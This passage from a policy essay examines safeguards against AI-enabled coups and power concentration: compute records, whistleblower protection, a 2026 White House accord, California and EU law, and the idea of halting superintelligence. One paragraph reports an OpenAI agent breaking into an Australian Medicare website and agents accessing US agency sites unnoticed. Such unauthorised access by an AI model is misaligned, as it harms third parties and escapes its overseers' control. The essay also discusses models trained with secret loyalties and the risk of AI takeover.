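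Records of computing use would help outsiders see what audits miss. If a tenth of a company's chips had been working for three months on a project known only to the chief executive's office, a regulator would have a reason to ask about it. The records wouldn't show what the project was for, and a careful plotter might hide it inside a larger one. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it would be difficult to hide if the records were accurate.

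Companies are poor judges of what to disclose about themselves. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, it left the case off a list of incidents it published with its own incident-reporting protocol. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of two US government agencies, which OpenAI had not noticed.

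According to New York Times reporting that Görgen cites, OpenAI staff told management months before the Hugging Face attack that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests. Managers answered that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Protecting the jobs of staff who take such warnings to a regulator is probably the cheapest safeguard in this section.

Whistleblowing becomes a weaker safeguard as AI replaces staff. A company with 30 researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 3,000, however good the law is. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems should alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. If a company's models handle ten million conversations a day and wrongly raise the alarm in one of every 100,000, the outsiders will get 100 false reports a day, which a small office could read. The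 harder problem is that an executive who can retrain the models can also train them not to report him.

### What is in force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promise four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

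According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord's one-page text names the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems or gain access in ways nobody intended. The list does not include a model's loyalty to one person. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone.

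An external auditor might still come across a hidden loyalty while looking for something else. The auditor would then report it to the company's board, and at Meta one man holds a majority of the votes that elect the board. Reporting to the board is a reasonable way to handle accidents, which a controlling owner also wants to prevent, but it gives little protection against the owner.

More measures may follow. Trump has announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which the law firm Crowell & Moring expects to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning a joint body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It might produce better technical rules than a ministry could, but the companies would be writing rules for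 themselves.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators working inside a company every day could see internal models that customers never use, where a secret loyalty would probably start. They are less useful if the company can remove them or stop them from publishing what they find, and for now it can do both.

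Binding laws exist, although legislators had other dangers in mind when they wrote them:

- California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A bloodless coup might not qualify.
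- The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The accompanying code of practice singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The parts of the EU AI Act most relevant to power concentration limit how governments use AI. They ban social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. But the act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the systems that people staging a coup would need most.

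The next American rules on military AI could come in the annual defence authorisation act. Negotiators were still working on the final version for fiscal 2027 in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes open disputes between Congress and the Pentagon over the preceding year. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Their victory gives the next Congress more reason to check the president.

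Meanwhile, MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate's spending bill would add $3 billion for a Pentagon group that develops and buys drones. The administration has also asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own. Government-owned data centres would protect the military from a supplier that threatens to switch off its service, but they would also remove one of the few outside parties that could refuse a president.

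### One project or many

Most of these measures work better when several organisations have AI of similar quality. One company's model can examine another's, and a customer who is refused can go elsewhere. But closely matched companies also have reason to hurry, because they may lose the lead if they spend a month on safety tests. Cotra recognises this tension, and adds that nobody can fine-tune an industry to keep its leading companies equally advanced.

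A single AI project, run by a government or a group of companies, would be freer to slow down. It could spend more on safety and would have fewer buildings to guard against foreign spies. But it would be the only source of AI for the army and the civil service, and outsiders would have no equally good model to check it with.

Whether a single AI project is safer than several racing ones depends partly on how likely each racing project is to lose control of its AI. As a rough illustration, suppose a single unhurried project has a 2 percent chance of losing control and a 15 percent chance that somebody captures it and uses it to take power. The chance of at least one of these is about 17 percent. Now suppose five projects race, each with a 5 percent chance of losing control, and competition reduces the chance of a takeover by people to 3 percent. The total is about 25 percent, so the single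 project looks safer. If each racing project has only a 2 percent chance of losing control, the total falls to about 12 percent and the five look safer. The two arrangements are about equally risky at 3 percent.

Nobody knows the real numbers to within a few percentage points, so such a comparison is weak support for either side. But if good safeguards reduced the single project's risk of capture from 15 to 5 percent, its total risk would be 7 percent, lower than in either version of the race. How well a government could protect a central project from its own leaders therefore matters more than the number of projects.

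Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does it anyway, they want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several organisations to be licensed to sell access to what it builds. They prefer a partnership with private companies to full nationalisation. They cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, as a precedent for sharing decisions.

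Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in early 1948. Britain did not yet have a bomb of its own, so it had little to bargain with once the war was over. Allied countries that want a lasting say in a central AI project would probably need to host part of its hardware on their own soil and have staff who could run it.

### Halting work on superintelligence

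Some people reject both options. Nate Sharpe, a reader of Cotra's essay, asked whether it would be better to avoid the trade-off by preventing AI from matching human researchers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

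Halting the development of superintelligence would prevent anyone from having exclusive access to it. A halt would keep a short lead from growing into a decisive one and give legislatures time to pass laws that they would otherwise pass too late. It would also address the risk of AI takeover, which most of the safeguards above don't.

A ban would have to begin well below superintelligence, because AI that automates research might be able to produce its own successors within months. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for stopping AI development, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took. It would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

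The main objection is that enforcement would give a state powers that a would-be ruler would want to take over, such as inspecting every cluster of 17 chips and forbidding scientists to publish. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations to train with today's methods, and better methods reduce the requirement by two-thirds each year. After slightly more than four years, it would fit under the limit. Governments would then have to lower the limit repeatedly and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, or restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training, as the draft treaty does.

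Supporters of chip inspections can answer that stopping a technology takes much less power than using it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has never been in a position to rule anyone, because it owns no bombs and depends on governments to act on its reports. A chip inspectorate could be equally weak. But a weak inspectorate can also fail, as when North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. When governments do act, they may act on false claims, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003.

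The disagreement is largely about what the enforcers would need. A halt could concentrate far less power than the race it replaces if counting chips and measuring electricity is enough to enforce it. But if enforcers can find hidden projects only by using better AI than anyone else is allowed to have, they hold the monopoly that the ban was meant to prevent. Large data centres are easy to see today, so counting chips and measuring electricity seems more likely to be enough for the next few years than for the next few decades.

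A halt would also leave existing AI in place. To stage a coup, the president would need obedient drones, software that plans operations and some means of watching the opposition, none of which requires superintelligence. A country that signed the treaty would still have to decide how many people must approve an order to its machines.
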